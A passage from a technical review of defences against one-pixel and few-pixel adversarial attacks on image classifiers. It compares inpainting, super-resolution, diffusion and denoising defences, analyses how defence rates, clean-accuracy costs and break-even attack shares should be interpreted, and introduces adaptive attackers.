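where $M_k$ is 1 at the hidden pixels and 0 elsewhere, $F$ is the autoencoder and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Training minimises the absolute difference between the autoencoder's output and the original image.

An altered pixel therefore does not affect its own replacement, because the mask removes it from the autoencoder's input. It can still affect the surrounding pixels. With randomly chosen masks, about 90% of its neighbours will be in a different mask, so the input includes the altered pixel when the autoencoder predicts them.

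If the autoencoder simply replaced each pixel with the average of its eight neighbours, changing one pixel by 200 steps would shift each of its neighbours by 25. The altered pixel itself would return to normal, and the Euclidean size of the change would fall from 200 steps to about 71.

Vargas and colleagues also built a version based on super-resolution, which turns a small picture into a larger, sharper one. This version adds random noise to the image, uses a trained network to enlarge it from 32 by 32 to 128 by 128 pixels, and then shrinks it again. The network is the generator from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

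The group ran each attack on 500 random CIFAR-10 test images. They appear to have attacked the complete systems, including the reconstruction step, which is a harder test than repairing images made to fool an undefended classifier. The table gives attack success rates, so lower figures mean a better defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | One pixel | Ten pixels | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet) | 93.0% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
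| None (AllConv) | 87.5% | 17.8% | 73.0% | 95.8% |
| Inpainting every pixel | 89.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 94.4% |
| Noise and super-resolution | 83.8% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| Spatial smoothing | 78.6% | 13.2% | 52.2% | 98.8% |
| JPEG compression | 73.0% | 66.2% | 99.6% | 92.6% |

Vargas and colleagues don't say which images they included when calculating these attack success rates. They presumably excluded images that the inpainting system already got wrong without an attack, because it misclassified 10.6% of unattacked images but the attacks succeeded only about 4% of the time.

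Inpainting was the best of these defences against few-pixel attacks and reduced accuracy the least, by 3.6 percentage points compared with the ResNet. It outperformed spatial smoothing by much more with ten pixels than with one. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the defences used different classifiers. Vargas and colleagues used AllConv for smoothing and JPEG, and ResNet for super-resolution. For inpainting, they report the same results twice but name AllConv in one part of the paper and ResNet in another. Compared with the undefended AllConv, smoothing made both few-pixel attacks less successful, but JPEG compression made the one-pixel attack nearly four times as successful.

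Inpainting did little against PGD, because the autoencoder receives 90% of the image each time and PGD has altered all of it. Adding adversarial training with FGSM images reduced PGD's success rate to 12.6%, and clean accuracy was 88.5%. The success rates of the one-pixel and ten-pixel attacks also fell slightly, to 2.8% and 3.8%.

The results above are for masks made of single pixels, but the size of the hidden pieces matters too. With pieces four pixels across, the ten-pixel attack succeeded 59.2% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 82.8%. With pieces eight pixels across, the figures were 65.6% and 74.9%. The autoencoder has to fill in more when the hole is larger, and an altered pixel at the edge can distort the whole prediction. Vargas and colleagues show a picture of a car where this appears to have made the disturbance stronger. Larger pieces did help against PGD, reducing its success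 rate to 39.6% at four pixels across and 27.6% at eight, so a defender can't choose the best size without knowing which type of attack to expect.

Vargas and colleagues argue that corrupting the image before rebuilding it usually improves robustness, but their evidence on few-pixel attacks is mixed. They tested the super-resolution system with and without added noise in four training setups using ResNet. The noise made the ten-pixel attack less successful in three setups, but helped against the one-pixel attack in only two.

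One super-resolution network was trained on images with scattered black and white pixels added as noise. Adding the same noise to the image at prediction time raised the one-pixel attack's success rate from 4.0% to 17.4%, and adding more raised it to 72.6%. Noise that resembles an attack can therefore help train a network to repair images, but adding it at prediction time can undo some of the benefit.

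The inpainting system also did well on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One-pixel attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 96.4%. The ten-pixel rate was 4.0% in one results table and 1.8% in another, and Vargas and colleagues don't explain the difference. They give no result for an undefended network on SVHN, so it is unclear how much of this resistance came from the reconstruction. Feature Scattering, a form of adversarial training, did better still against few-pixel attacks, which succeeded 0% of the time with one pixel and 1.0% with ten. On CIFAR-10, however, Feature Scattering failed against 58.6% of ten-pixel attacks.

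### Repainting influential regions with a diffusion model

More recent defences use diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. These models can fill in missing regions with much more convincing detail than a small autoencoder can. Popovici (2025), in *MSID*, used one to repaint only the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's answer. The defence, Multi-Scale Inpainting Defense, has four steps:

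1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are groups of adjoining pixels with similar colours, at several sizes.
2. Cover each superpixel in turn and measure how the classifier's output changes. Combine the results from all sizes into one map of influential regions.
3. Convert the map into a mask and have the diffusion model repaint the masked regions.
4. Remove visible artefacts with a further sampling step.

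Popovici compared several ways of covering a superpixel in step 2, including painting it black, filling it with a colour taken from the image and blurring it. The choice matters because the cover can change the classifier's answer. For instance, a black patch on a bright sky might look like an object.

On CIFAR-10, the defence kept a clean accuracy of 90.86%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, its accuracy was up to 5.42 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods that clean images before classification. The improvement on ImageNet was up to 10.75 points. Popovici also tested the defence against attacks that bend the image or change its colours, attacks adapted to the defence, and PGD. None of these attacks limits the number of changed pixels, so the results don't show how well the defence handles one-pixel or N-pixel attacks.

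It will probably work on some of them. Covering the region that contains the altered pixel should often restore the original label, which would make that region stand out on the map. The defender also only needs to find the region, which is easier than finding the exact pixel. However, the most influential region of a clean image is often the object itself. If the diffusion model repaints a bird's head to remove one bright pixel, it may produce a convincing head of a different animal.

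## How do reported defence rates change with the number of altered pixels?

Reported defence rates barely fall as the attacker alters more pixels. The Patch Selection Denoiser, which replaces suspect patches with denoised ones, fell from 98.6% with one altered pixel to 97.8% with five. The reconstruction defence by Liu and colleagues, which compares pixels with their neighbours, stayed between 90% and 92% from one pixel to fifteen. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Even if the defence rate holds steady, more images stay misclassified when the attacker can alter more pixels, because the attack fools more images to begin with.

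### The results at each number of pixels

The table lists the defences with results for more than one N. The first two rows give defence rates, where higher is better. The other rows, from Vargas and colleagues' study, give attack success rates, where lower is better. A dash means no result for that N.

| Defence | Measure | 1 pixel | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Dataset and classifier | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
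| Patch Selection Denoiser | defence rate | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% | – | – | CIFAR-10; NiN and ResNet | attacked images, number unknown |
| Liu and colleagues' reconstruction | defence rate | 90–92% | 90–92% | 90–92% | 90–92% | 90–92% | CIFAR-10; plain CNN, NiN and ResNet | attacked images, 2,500 in total |
| None | attack success | 30.8% | – | – | 96.2% | – | CIFAR-10; ResNet | 500 per attack |
| None | attack success | 17.8% | – | – | 73.0% | – | CIFAR-10; AllConv | 500 per attack |
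| Inpainting every pixel | attack success | 4.2% | – | – | 4.4% | – | CIFAR-10; AllConv or ResNet | 500 per attack |
| Inpainting and adversarial training | attack success | 2.8% | – | – | 3.8% | – | CIFAR-10; AllConv or ResNet | 500 per attack |
| Noise and super-resolution | attack success | 9.2% | – | – | 10.7% | – | CIFAR-10; ResNet | 500 per attack |
| Spatial smoothing | attack success | 13.2% | – | – | 52.2% | – | CIFAR-10; AllConv | 500 per attack |
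| JPEG compression | attack success | 66.2% | – | – | 99.6% | – | CIFAR-10; AllConv | 500 per attack |
| Inpainting every pixel | attack success | 1.4% | – | – | 1.8% or 4.0% | – | SVHN | unclear |
| Feature Scattering | attack success | 0% | – | – | 1.0% | – | SVHN | unclear |

The classifiers in the first two rows and the figure of 2,500 images come from the review by Morshed and colleagues, and some of these entries may be wrong. The ResNet in the first row may be the denoiser rather than a classifier. The review's dataset table also lists a paper under CIFAR-10 that the review elsewhere describes as purely conceptual, with no numerical results.

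The abstracts of the first two studies don't specify whether the rates cover only the images on which the attack fooled the classifier or every image it was run on. If an attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 images and the defence recovers 15 of them, the defence rate is 50% of the 30 images but 85% of all 100. Vargas and colleagues' figures have a similar uncertainty.

Chen, Xu and Han also tested the Patch Selection Denoiser against JSMA, which usually alters many more pixels. The defence rate was 98.9%, their highest. This doesn't show how the rate changes at larger N, because JSMA also chooses its pixels differently from the one-, three- and five-pixel attacks. The same problem affects Zuo and colleagues' results for AEPecker, which they tested against JSMA and CW-L0 without fixing N.

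Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, tested three more defences on a ResNet: adversarial training, feature squeezing and total variance minimisation, which smooths an image by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels. They limited attacks to one, three, five or ten altered pixels and concluded that current defences are vulnerable at every limit. They used a strict standard, calling a classifier safe at a given N only if no attack succeeds.

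*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) reports results for larger numbers of pixels, using a defence that recovers an image's main wave patterns. In one experiment, altering 30 pixels lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the defence raised it to 83.1%. A second attack, with no limit on the number of pixels it could alter, lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 0%, and the defence raised it to 85.7%. The defence reversed about 92% of the first drop and 98% of the second, but the two attacks differ too much to show a trend.

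### Why the fall is so shallow

The first two defences in the table work best when an altered pixel has clean neighbours, and most altered pixels still have them when an attacker changes fifteen pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A 32 by 32 image contains 523,776 possible pairs of pixels, and only 3,906 of them touch, including diagonally. If the altered pixels are in random positions, the average number of touching pairs is

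$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\times\frac{3906}{523776}.$$

The expected number of touching pairs is about 0.07 for five altered pixels and 0.8 for fifteen. In nearly half of images with fifteen altered pixels, no two of them touch, so the defence has to make fifteen separate one-pixel repairs.

The defence still has more chances to make a mistake when it must repair fifteen pixels instead of one. If it missed each altered pixel 1% of the time, independently, it would repair all fifteen in only 86% of images. But it may not need to repair them all, because an attack that needed fifteen changes to cross the boundary between two classes will often fail once the defence has removed fourteen.

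Real attacks don't alter pixels at random. Vargas and Su found that successful one-pixel attacks tend to be nearer the centre of the image. Even if all fifteen pixels fell at random within the central 16 by 16 square, only about three pairs would touch on average, and most of the pixels would have no altered neighbour.

The JSMA result suggests that the Patch Selection Denoiser can also handle some altered pixels that touch each other. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, JSMA altered 80 to 100 pixels on average. If Chen, Xu and Han's attacks altered a similar number, in random positions, about half of the altered pixels would touch another one.

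### What if the altered pixels are next to each other?

An attacker who deliberately groups the pixels presents a different problem. Suppose a defence replaces any pixel that differs from the average of its eight neighbours by more than 100, and an attacker paints a 3×3 white square (255) on a flat grey area (54):

| Pixel in the white square | Average of its neighbours | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
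| Centre | 255 | 0 | stays white |
| Middle of a side | 180 | 75 | stays white |
| Corner | 129 | 126 | becomes 129 |

The defence leaves five of the nine pixels white and makes the four corners much too bright. It would have removed all nine if they had been far apart. A 3×3 median filter has the same weakness. The results for fifteen scattered pixels are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence handles nine adjacent ones.

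Neither Chen, Xu and Han nor Liu and colleagues mention a test with adjacent pixels in their abstracts. Bafna and colleagues tested a clustered attack on ImageNet called the adversarial patch, a small printed picture that can make a classifier label almost any scene as a toaster. Their recovery guarantee depends on how many pixels the attacker alters, not on where they are, so grouping them doesn't weaken it. But a patch can alter far more pixels than the attacks in the table.

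Della Torca's doctoral thesis, *Secure and Efficient Deep Learning*, describes a few-pixel attack called N-Pixels that concentrates its changes in one area. The attack traces the network's most influential features back to a section of the image, then searches for the smallest change to a cluster of pixels there that fools the network. It fooled an undefended ResNet-24 on 91.9% of CIFAR-10 images. This isn't a result for a particular N, because the attack limits how visible the changes are instead of fixing the number of pixels. It would still be a useful test for defences that rely on unaltered neighbouring pixels.

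The thesis also introduces Incremental Pixels, an attack that alters as few pixels as it can, up to 1% of the image. On CIFAR-10, where the limit is ten pixels, it succeeded 49.75% of the time, compared with 44.90% for a ten-pixel version of the original attack. Della Torca suggests that automated detectors may spot its scattered changes more easily, but leaves testing this to future work.

### Could the differences be chance?

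If Liu and colleagues divided their 2,500 attacked images equally among the five values of N, they had 500 for each. For a defence rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{500}}\approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 percentage points either way. That range, from 87.4% to 92.6%, covers all of their results. Two rates near 90% would have to differ by about 3.7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, assuming that each rate came from a separate sample of images.

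The margin would be even wider, at 4.8 points, if the attack fooled only 150 of the 500 images with one pixel and the group calculated the defence rate from those. The results are therefore compatible with either no fall or a real fall of several points that the study was too small to detect.

The Patch Selection Denoiser's defence rate fell by 0.8 percentage points between one altered pixel and five. If each N was tested on 500 images, that would be a drop of four defended images, from 493 to 489. Chen, Xu and Han would have needed about 2,100 images at each N for a difference this small to be statistically significant.

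The share of attacks that the defence failed to stop rose from 1.4% to 2.2%, an increase of more than half. If this increase is real, it matters against an attacker who can try many images, but it is easy to overlook when the defence rate is close to 100%.

In Vargas and colleagues' study, the inpainting defence's results on CIFAR-10 for one and ten altered pixels differ by about one image in 500. The rise for spatial smoothing is much larger, too large to be due to chance. The attack may have found groups of pixels that survive the filter.

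### How a steady rate can hide falling accuracy

A larger N also changes which images the defence has to repair. Kotyan and Vargas used differential evolution to attack an undefended ResNet on 100 random CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded on 24% of them with one pixel, 70% with three, 75% with five and 79% with ten. The margins of error are eight or nine points, so the increase from one pixel to three is clear, but the smaller increases after that could be due to chance.

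Now apply those success rates to 1,000 images that a classifier gets right, with a defence that always recovers 90% of the fooled images and doesn't affect the others:

| Pixels altered | Fooled by the attack | Recovered by the defence | Still wrong | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 216 | 24 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 700 | 630 | 70 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 750 | 675 | 75 | 92.5% |
| 10 | 790 | 711 | 79 | 92.1% |

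The defence rate is the same in every row, but the number of wrong labels more than triples. To keep accuracy at 97.6% against ten pixels, the defence would have to recover 97% of the fooled images instead of 90%.

Vargas and colleagues found a similar pattern for spatial smoothing. On AllConv, smoothing reduced the success rate of the one-pixel attack by 26% (from 17.8% to 13.2%) and that of the ten-pixel attack by 28% (from 73.0% to 52.2%). The relative reduction was slightly larger for the ten-pixel attack, but that attack succeeded about four times as often as the one-pixel attack, with or without smoothing.

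The overall rate can also stay the same while the defence does worse on some of the images. In the example above, the 240 images vulnerable to a one-pixel attack should also be vulnerable to a ten-pixel attack. Suppose the defence recovers 216 of them (90%) after a one-pixel attack but only 192 (80%) after a ten-pixel attack. If it also recovers 519 of the 550 images vulnerable only to the ten-pixel attack, its overall rate at ten pixels is still 90%.

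This is plausible because the newly fooled images are ones that a one-pixel attack couldn't fool. The classifier was probably more confident about them, so an imperfect repair may be enough to restore the right label. The effect could also be reversed if the attacks that fool these images do damage that is harder to undo.

Researchers can avoid these problems by attacking the same images at every N and reporting accuracy on all of them, including those on which the attack failed. Bafna and colleagues report accuracy before the attack, after it and after the repair, but not for a series of N. Reporting the defence rate separately for images on which a one-pixel attack can succeed would show whether repairs get worse as N grows.

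### Can the studies be compared with each other?

Comparing rates between studies is harder, because the attacks and images differ even when N is the same. Della Torca reports success rates of 97.2% and 11.18% in two sets of experiments with the one-pixel attack on a ResNet-24 trained on CIFAR-10. The lower rate comes from a search with 5 candidates and 10 generations, whereas Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and up to 100 generations. A defence tested only on images where the small search succeeded would face a different, probably more fragile, set.

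Reported defence rates also depend on image size. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (2019) reports that a compressive recovery defence substantially improves accuracy after one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. The defence first enlarges the images to 125 by 125 pixels so that its mathematical conditions hold while it keeps 275 wave patterns per colour channel. This reduces one pixel's share of the image from about 0.1% to about 0.006%. The attack still fooled the network on every image the network had previously classified correctly, a far higher success rate than in most other studies.

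Morshed and colleagues found these differences throughout the field. They rate only four of the 32 studies in their 2026 review as having high dataset diversity. Most of the studies rely on small or narrow datasets, especially MNIST and CIFAR-10. The reviewers consider 28 of the studies reproducible, but found full code repositories for only two. Because the studies share no test protocol, the reviewers call for tests that use the same datasets, networks and measures.

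The review's comparisons of defences can mislead. One chart puts the Patch Selection Denoiser's 98.6% against one-pixel attacks beside JPEG compression's 87.5% against FGSM, which alters the whole image. A timeline presents defences as improving from 90% for the Patch Selection Denoiser to 92% for Liu and colleagues' reconstruction, although the review gives 98.6% for the Patch Selection Denoiser elsewhere.

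The evidence also comes almost entirely from older convolutional networks, and none of the 32 studies tested whether vision transformers resist one-pixel attacks. Morshed and colleagues suggest that transformers might dilute the effect of a single altered pixel because they process images in patches, and propose testing this by running the same attacks on both types of network.

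## How much ordinary accuracy does a defence cost?

A defence can reduce the quality of images that nobody has attacked, and it can make the classifier mislabel some that it used to get right, which lowers its clean accuracy. Filters and denoisers that process the whole image commonly lower clean accuracy by about four to nine percentage points, while defences that repair only suspect pixels can lower it less. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends mainly on what share of the images an attacker has altered.

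### Image quality and accuracy

The same one-pixel change gives a higher PSNR in a larger image. Changing one pixel by 128 steps in every channel gives a PSNR of about 36 decibels in a CIFAR-10 image and about 53 decibels in a 224 by 224 image.

The structural similarity index measure (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching windows $x$ and $y$ in the two images:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},$$

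where $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for values up to 255, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all its windows.

Raising one pixel from 100 to 228 in a flat grey 8 by 8 window lowers the window's SSIM from 1 to 0.19. If the window instead has a texture with a standard deviation of about 32 steps, and the pixel starts at the average brightness, the same increase lowers SSIM only to 0.89. PSNR is the same in both cases, so SSIM is closer to what a viewer would notice, but it doesn't measure whether the classifier gets the label right.

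A filter can improve these scores and still erase the detail that determines the class. Suppose a 32×32 grey image shows an 80 speed-limit sign, and two pixels, each 100 grey levels darker than the background, close the left side of the 8. An attacker changes a pixel elsewhere by 200 levels. A filter restores that pixel exactly but also changes the two dark pixels to the background shade, so the sign now reads 30. The total squared error still falls from 40,000 to 20,000, and the PSNR rises from 32.2 to 35.2 decibels.

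Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) similarly found, in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, that image quality can improve with little gain in accuracy. They attacked a ResNet-152 on ImageNet photographs with FGSM, which moved each value by up to 8 steps, and then deleted a random part of these changes. A real defender couldn't do this, because it requires the clean image. Deleting half of the changes hardly helped, and deleting 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. If all the changes were the same size, deleting 80% of them would raise the PSNR by 7 decibels, from about 30 to 37.

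That result concerns an attack on the whole image. A defence that restores the altered pixel exactly removes a one-pixel attack completely. The experiment is more of a warning about partial repairs, such as a denoiser that misses one of five altered pixels or only partly restores a pixel's original value.

### What sets the accuracy cost

A defence reduces ordinary accuracy more when it replaces more genuine detail. Le (2022) shows this with a very simple defence in *Emulated Autoencoder*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington. Le first enlarged the 32 by 32 photographs to 224 by 224, the image size on which the classifiers had been pretrained. The defence then shrank them to an intermediate size and enlarged them back to 224 by 224.

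These results are for EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 photographs grouped into 20 classes. The F1 score combines the share of a class's images that the classifier identifies correctly with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Le averages this score over the classes. The attack is PGD, which changes the whole image.

| Intermediate size | F1 on clean images | F1 under PGD |
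|---|---|---|
| no defence | 89.2% | below 2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 87.8% | 45.9% |
| 32 | 89.8% | 74.1% |
| 28 | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| 24 | 82.5% | 76.6% |
| 16 | 58.9% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 13.8% | 13.7% |

Shrinking the enlarged photographs back to their original size, 32 pixels across, did not reduce accuracy on clean images, because the defence discarded only pixels that the enlargement had added. Below 32, it discarded real detail. At 16 and 8 pixels, the attack made almost no further difference to accuracy, but only because the classifier was already failing on clean images.

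The table also shows that a defence's result against PGD can be a poor predictor of its result against a few-pixel attack. The usual one-pixel attack on CIFAR images alters the 32 by 32 original. Enlarging that image and shrinking it back to 32 by 32 would leave the change almost intact. Shrinking it to 28 by 28 instead would leave between about a fifth and nearly all of the change, depending on where the pixel fell on the new grid.

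The accuracy lost to filtering depends on image resolution, because a given window covers more of a small image. A 3 by 3 window is 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02% of a 224 by 224 one, so a detail that fills one pixel in the small image may fill dozens in the large one and survive the filter. In practice, higher resolution can help less than those percentages suggest. The 2 by 2 median filter that Xu and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.3 on ImageNet.

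For defences that replace only suspect patches, the detection threshold determines how often they alter clean images. If a defence divides a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches and wrongly replaces each with an independent probability of 0.1%, it alters about 23% of clean images. If one in 50 of those images then loses its correct label, accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point. A stricter threshold would lower both figures but leave more adversarial pixels in place.

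Retraining the classifier on filtered images can recover some of the lost accuracy. If the filter only dims the two pixels that distinguish an 8 from a 3, the classifier can learn to rely on the fainter pixels, but if it removes them completely, the two digits become identical and retraining can't help. Le did not retrain the classifiers, so training them on shrunken images might have reduced the accuracy losses in the table.

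### Do patch repairs have side effects?

Published descriptions of the Patch Selection Denoiser disagree about how much it lowers accuracy on clean images. Its designers say it has almost no side effects on them, which fits the way the method works, but their abstract gives no figure to support the claim.

In the same row of their table, Morshed and colleagues list altered clean image quality as the method's limitation but preserved clean images as a notable result. They give no measurement for either table entry. In their text, they warn that the method risks changing legitimate features.

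The two descriptions may refer to different effects. A defence that repaints a few clean patches lowers image quality, but it barely reduces accuracy if the labels stay the same. To settle this, a researcher would have to run the defence on unattacked images and count how many have a patch replaced and how many get a different label.

### Training time and running time

Le also measured how long denoisers take to run. A defence that is accurate enough may still be too slow to use. The accuracy losses in this table are Le's rounded summaries for three classifiers, and the running times are for 1,000 images.

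| Denoiser | Average training time | Time on a graphics processor | Time on an ordinary processor | Loss of clean F1, CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated Autoencoder | none | 0.023 s | 0.45 s | about 4% / 4% |
| JPEG compression | none | not tested | 2.25 s | about 4% / 4% |
| Total variance minimisation | none | not tested | 329 s | about 4% / 4% |
| Non-local means | none | not tested | 433 s | hardly any |
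| Autoencoder | 8.1 hours | 3.23 s | 109 s | hardly any |
| U-Net | 8.3 hours | 7.7 s | 471 s | hardly any |
| Variational autoencoder | 22.1 hours | 3.02 s | 8,388 s | about 10% / 6% |
| Noise2Self | none | not tested | 99 s | at least 20% / 35% |

The summary slightly understates the loss for the Emulated Autoencoder. Le's detailed CIFAR-100 results at size 28 show drops of 3.6, 5.6 and 5.2 points on the three classifiers. On German traffic signs, Le reports no drop for most denoisers, but the Emulated Autoencoder scored between 95% and 96%, while the undefended classifiers all scored at least 97%.

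The classifiers alone took 3.0 to 4.4 seconds per 1,000 images on the graphics processor, so adding an autoencoder roughly doubled the total time. Le calculates that processing 95 million photographs, an estimate of Instagram's daily uploads, would take the variational autoencoder 3 days and 7 hours on one graphics processor and the Emulated Autoencoder 36 minutes.

The autoencoder and U-Net preserved clean accuracy best among the trained denoisers, but they were weaker against the attacks. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, the Emulated Autoencoder beat both by at least 7 points against PGD and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. All of Le's attacks could change the whole image, so the gains under attack don't apply to few-pixel attacks. The losses in clean accuracy and the running times still apply, because they don't depend on the attack.

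### When does a defence pay?

Suppose an attacker has altered a share $q$ of the images that a classifier receives. A defence raises accuracy on those images by $u$ percentage points and lowers it on the others by $c$ points. Overall accuracy then changes by

$$qu-(1-q)c, \qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad q>\frac{c}{u+c}.$$

If a defence raises accuracy on attacked images by 30 points and lowers it on unattacked images by 1 point, it improves overall accuracy once the attacked share exceeds 1/31, or about 3%. If it lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 5 points, the share has to exceed 5/35, or about 14%.

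The gain in accuracy under attack depends on how often the attack succeeds, as well as on the defence rate. If an attack fools the classifier on 30% of the images it targets and the defence recovers 90% of those, the gain is at most 27 percentage points. It is smaller if the defence also causes the classifier to mislabel some images on which the attack had failed. One-pixel attacks fail on most of the original CIFAR-10 images, so even a perfect defence can restore only a limited amount of accuracy.

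The defence by Vargas and colleagues, which inpaints every pixel, lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.6 points compared with an undefended ResNet. If their attack success rates count only images the classifier had classified correctly, the defence raised accuracy on attacked images by about 21 points for one-pixel attacks and 82 points for ten-pixel attacks. On these figures, it would raise overall accuracy when attackers had altered more than about 14% of images by one pixel each, or more than 4% by ten pixels each.

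A detector can lower the break-even share by sending only flagged images for repair. AEPecker's combined detector limits the loss of accuracy to about two points, so the break-even share for a gain of 30 points would be about 6% or lower.

Niu and colleagues' ImageNet results show how much the answer can vary between defences that lose similar amounts of clean accuracy. The researchers tested 1,000 images against PGD at several strengths, given here as the largest change to any value. The last two columns apply the formula to their results.

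| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 1 step | Accuracy, 8 steps | Break-even share, 1 step | Break-even share, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 63.7% | 27.1% | 6% | 12% |
| Pixel deflection | 74.9% | 51.1% | 7.1% | 7% | 36% |
| Adaptive compression | 70.0% | 65.7% | 53.7% | 12% | 14% |
| Adversarial training | 45.4% | 45.3% | 44.8% | 43% | 43% |

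Pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones, lowers ordinary accuracy about as much as JPEG compression does but improves accuracy much less against the stronger attack. Adaptive compression, the group's own method, splits the features that a network extracts into coarse and fine detail and compresses each differently. It lowers ordinary accuracy by 5.1 points more than JPEG compression does, so against the 8-step attack it is the better choice only if more than 16% of images are attacked. Against the 1-step attack, that share would have to exceed 72%.

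The same comparison casts doubt on Le's choice of 28 as the intermediate size. For EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-100, reducing the size from 32 to 28 raised F1 by 3.7 points under PGD but lowered it by 4.1 on clean images. If F1 behaves like accuracy here, the smaller size improves the overall score only when PGD has altered more than half of the images. The gain against DeepFool was larger, which lowers that threshold to about 23%, but size 28 did worse than size 32 against FGSM.

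Neither study included a few-pixel attack, so these break-even shares do not apply directly to one. Pixel deflection, for instance, would replace a single altered pixel only by chance.

### How likely is a one-pixel attack in practice?

Morshed and colleagues consider the one-pixel attack more useful for studying classifiers than for attacking real systems. In most experiments, the attacker sets exact pixel values in a digital image and feeds it directly to the classifier. A camera's sensor noise or blur, a change in lighting or viewing angle, or later compression or resizing can destroy a one-pixel change.

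Resizing an image can greatly weaken a one-pixel attack. If software shrinks a photograph from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side by averaging, each new pixel combines about 21 old ones, so changing one old pixel's value by 200 changes the new pixel's value by about 10. The attack keeps its full strength only if the attacker changes a pixel after the resizing.

The evidence for this view is incomplete. Morshed and colleagues write that several studies found compression, resizing or denoising enough to weaken or neutralise one-pixel changes, but they don't name the studies at that point. Vargas and colleagues found the opposite with JPEG compression, which made the one-pixel attack more successful. Morshed and colleagues' review also describes a physical attack on traffic-sign recognition that succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees, so small, localised attacks can sometimes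 work through a camera.

Purely digital systems have less protection. Morshed and colleagues give cloud-based medical image analysis and forensic image processing as examples, and argue that such systems should have to show robustness to digital attacks. For systems with cameras, they also want tests with attacks that are physically possible. An attacker who can change one pixel of a stored scan can usually change ten, so defenders of digital systems should also calculate the gain for larger N.

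Faulty hardware can also alter single pixels. Morshed and colleagues cite a study in which single-pixel changes, deliberate or accidental, noticeably reduced the performance of medical classifiers. Such faults could make altered images more common than they would be from attacks alone. Repairing an image altered by a fault probably helps less than repairing an attacked one, though, because a random change fools a classifier less often than one an attacker has searched for.

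The review does not estimate how often anyone attacks a working system this way. If attackers alter well under 1% of the images, a defence that reduces clean accuracy by several points will lower overall accuracy, however high its defence rate.

### When average accuracy is the wrong measure

The break-even formula gives every mistake equal weight, but in diagnosis mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a tumour and a classifier finds 18 of them. A defence that smooths away small bright spots causes it to miss five of those 18 but corrects six false alarms among the healthy patients. Average accuracy rises by 0.1 points, while the share of tumours found falls from 90% to 65%.

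Averaging F1 over classes, as Le does, gives rare classes more weight but can still hide a failure in one class. In the 43-class traffic-sign set, if F1 for one sign falls from 95% to 50%, the average drops by only about one point. Morshed and colleagues describe a related problem with an autoencoder for children's chest X-rays. It recovered 16% of accuracy under PGD, but class imbalance limited how well it protected pneumonia cases.

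A defender can put different weights on the errors. If a mistake on an attacked image does $w$ times as much harm as one on a clean image, the defence pays when

$$q>\frac{c}{wu+c}.$$

If a defence gains 30 points of accuracy on attacked images and loses 5 on clean ones, the break-even share of attacked images falls from 14% to 1.6% when mistakes on attacked images are ten times as harmful as mistakes on clean ones. It rises to 62.5% when mistakes on clean images are ten times as harmful. For a diagnostic system, the gain and loss should also be measured separately for each disease, since an attacker may target only one disease and a filter may erase the signs of another.

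## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most published defence rates for few-pixel attacks were measured on images made to fool the classifier alone, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who knows the defence is there. Researchers have attacked a few of the defences together with the classifier, with very different results. Inpainting every pixel kept the success rate of one-pixel and ten-pixel attacks below 5%. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented Bafna and colleagues' wave-pattern recovery in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

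### Three ways to test a defence

Researchers can give the attacker different amounts of access:

- **Pre-made images:** The researcher attacks the undefended classifier, then runs the resulting images through the defence. The attacker doesn't know that the defence exists.
- **Query access:** The attacker submits images to the defence and classifier together and reads the outputs, without needing to know what happens in between.
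- **Known design:** The attacker also knows how the defence works, so they can build a copy of it and tailor the attack to its weak points.

An adaptive attack targets the classifier and its defence together, using either query access or knowledge of the design. An oblivious attacker is unaware of the defence. According to *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018), Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defences fail against even an extremely weak opponent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that many detectors failed against this attacker, and that all existing detectors failed once the attacker took them into account.

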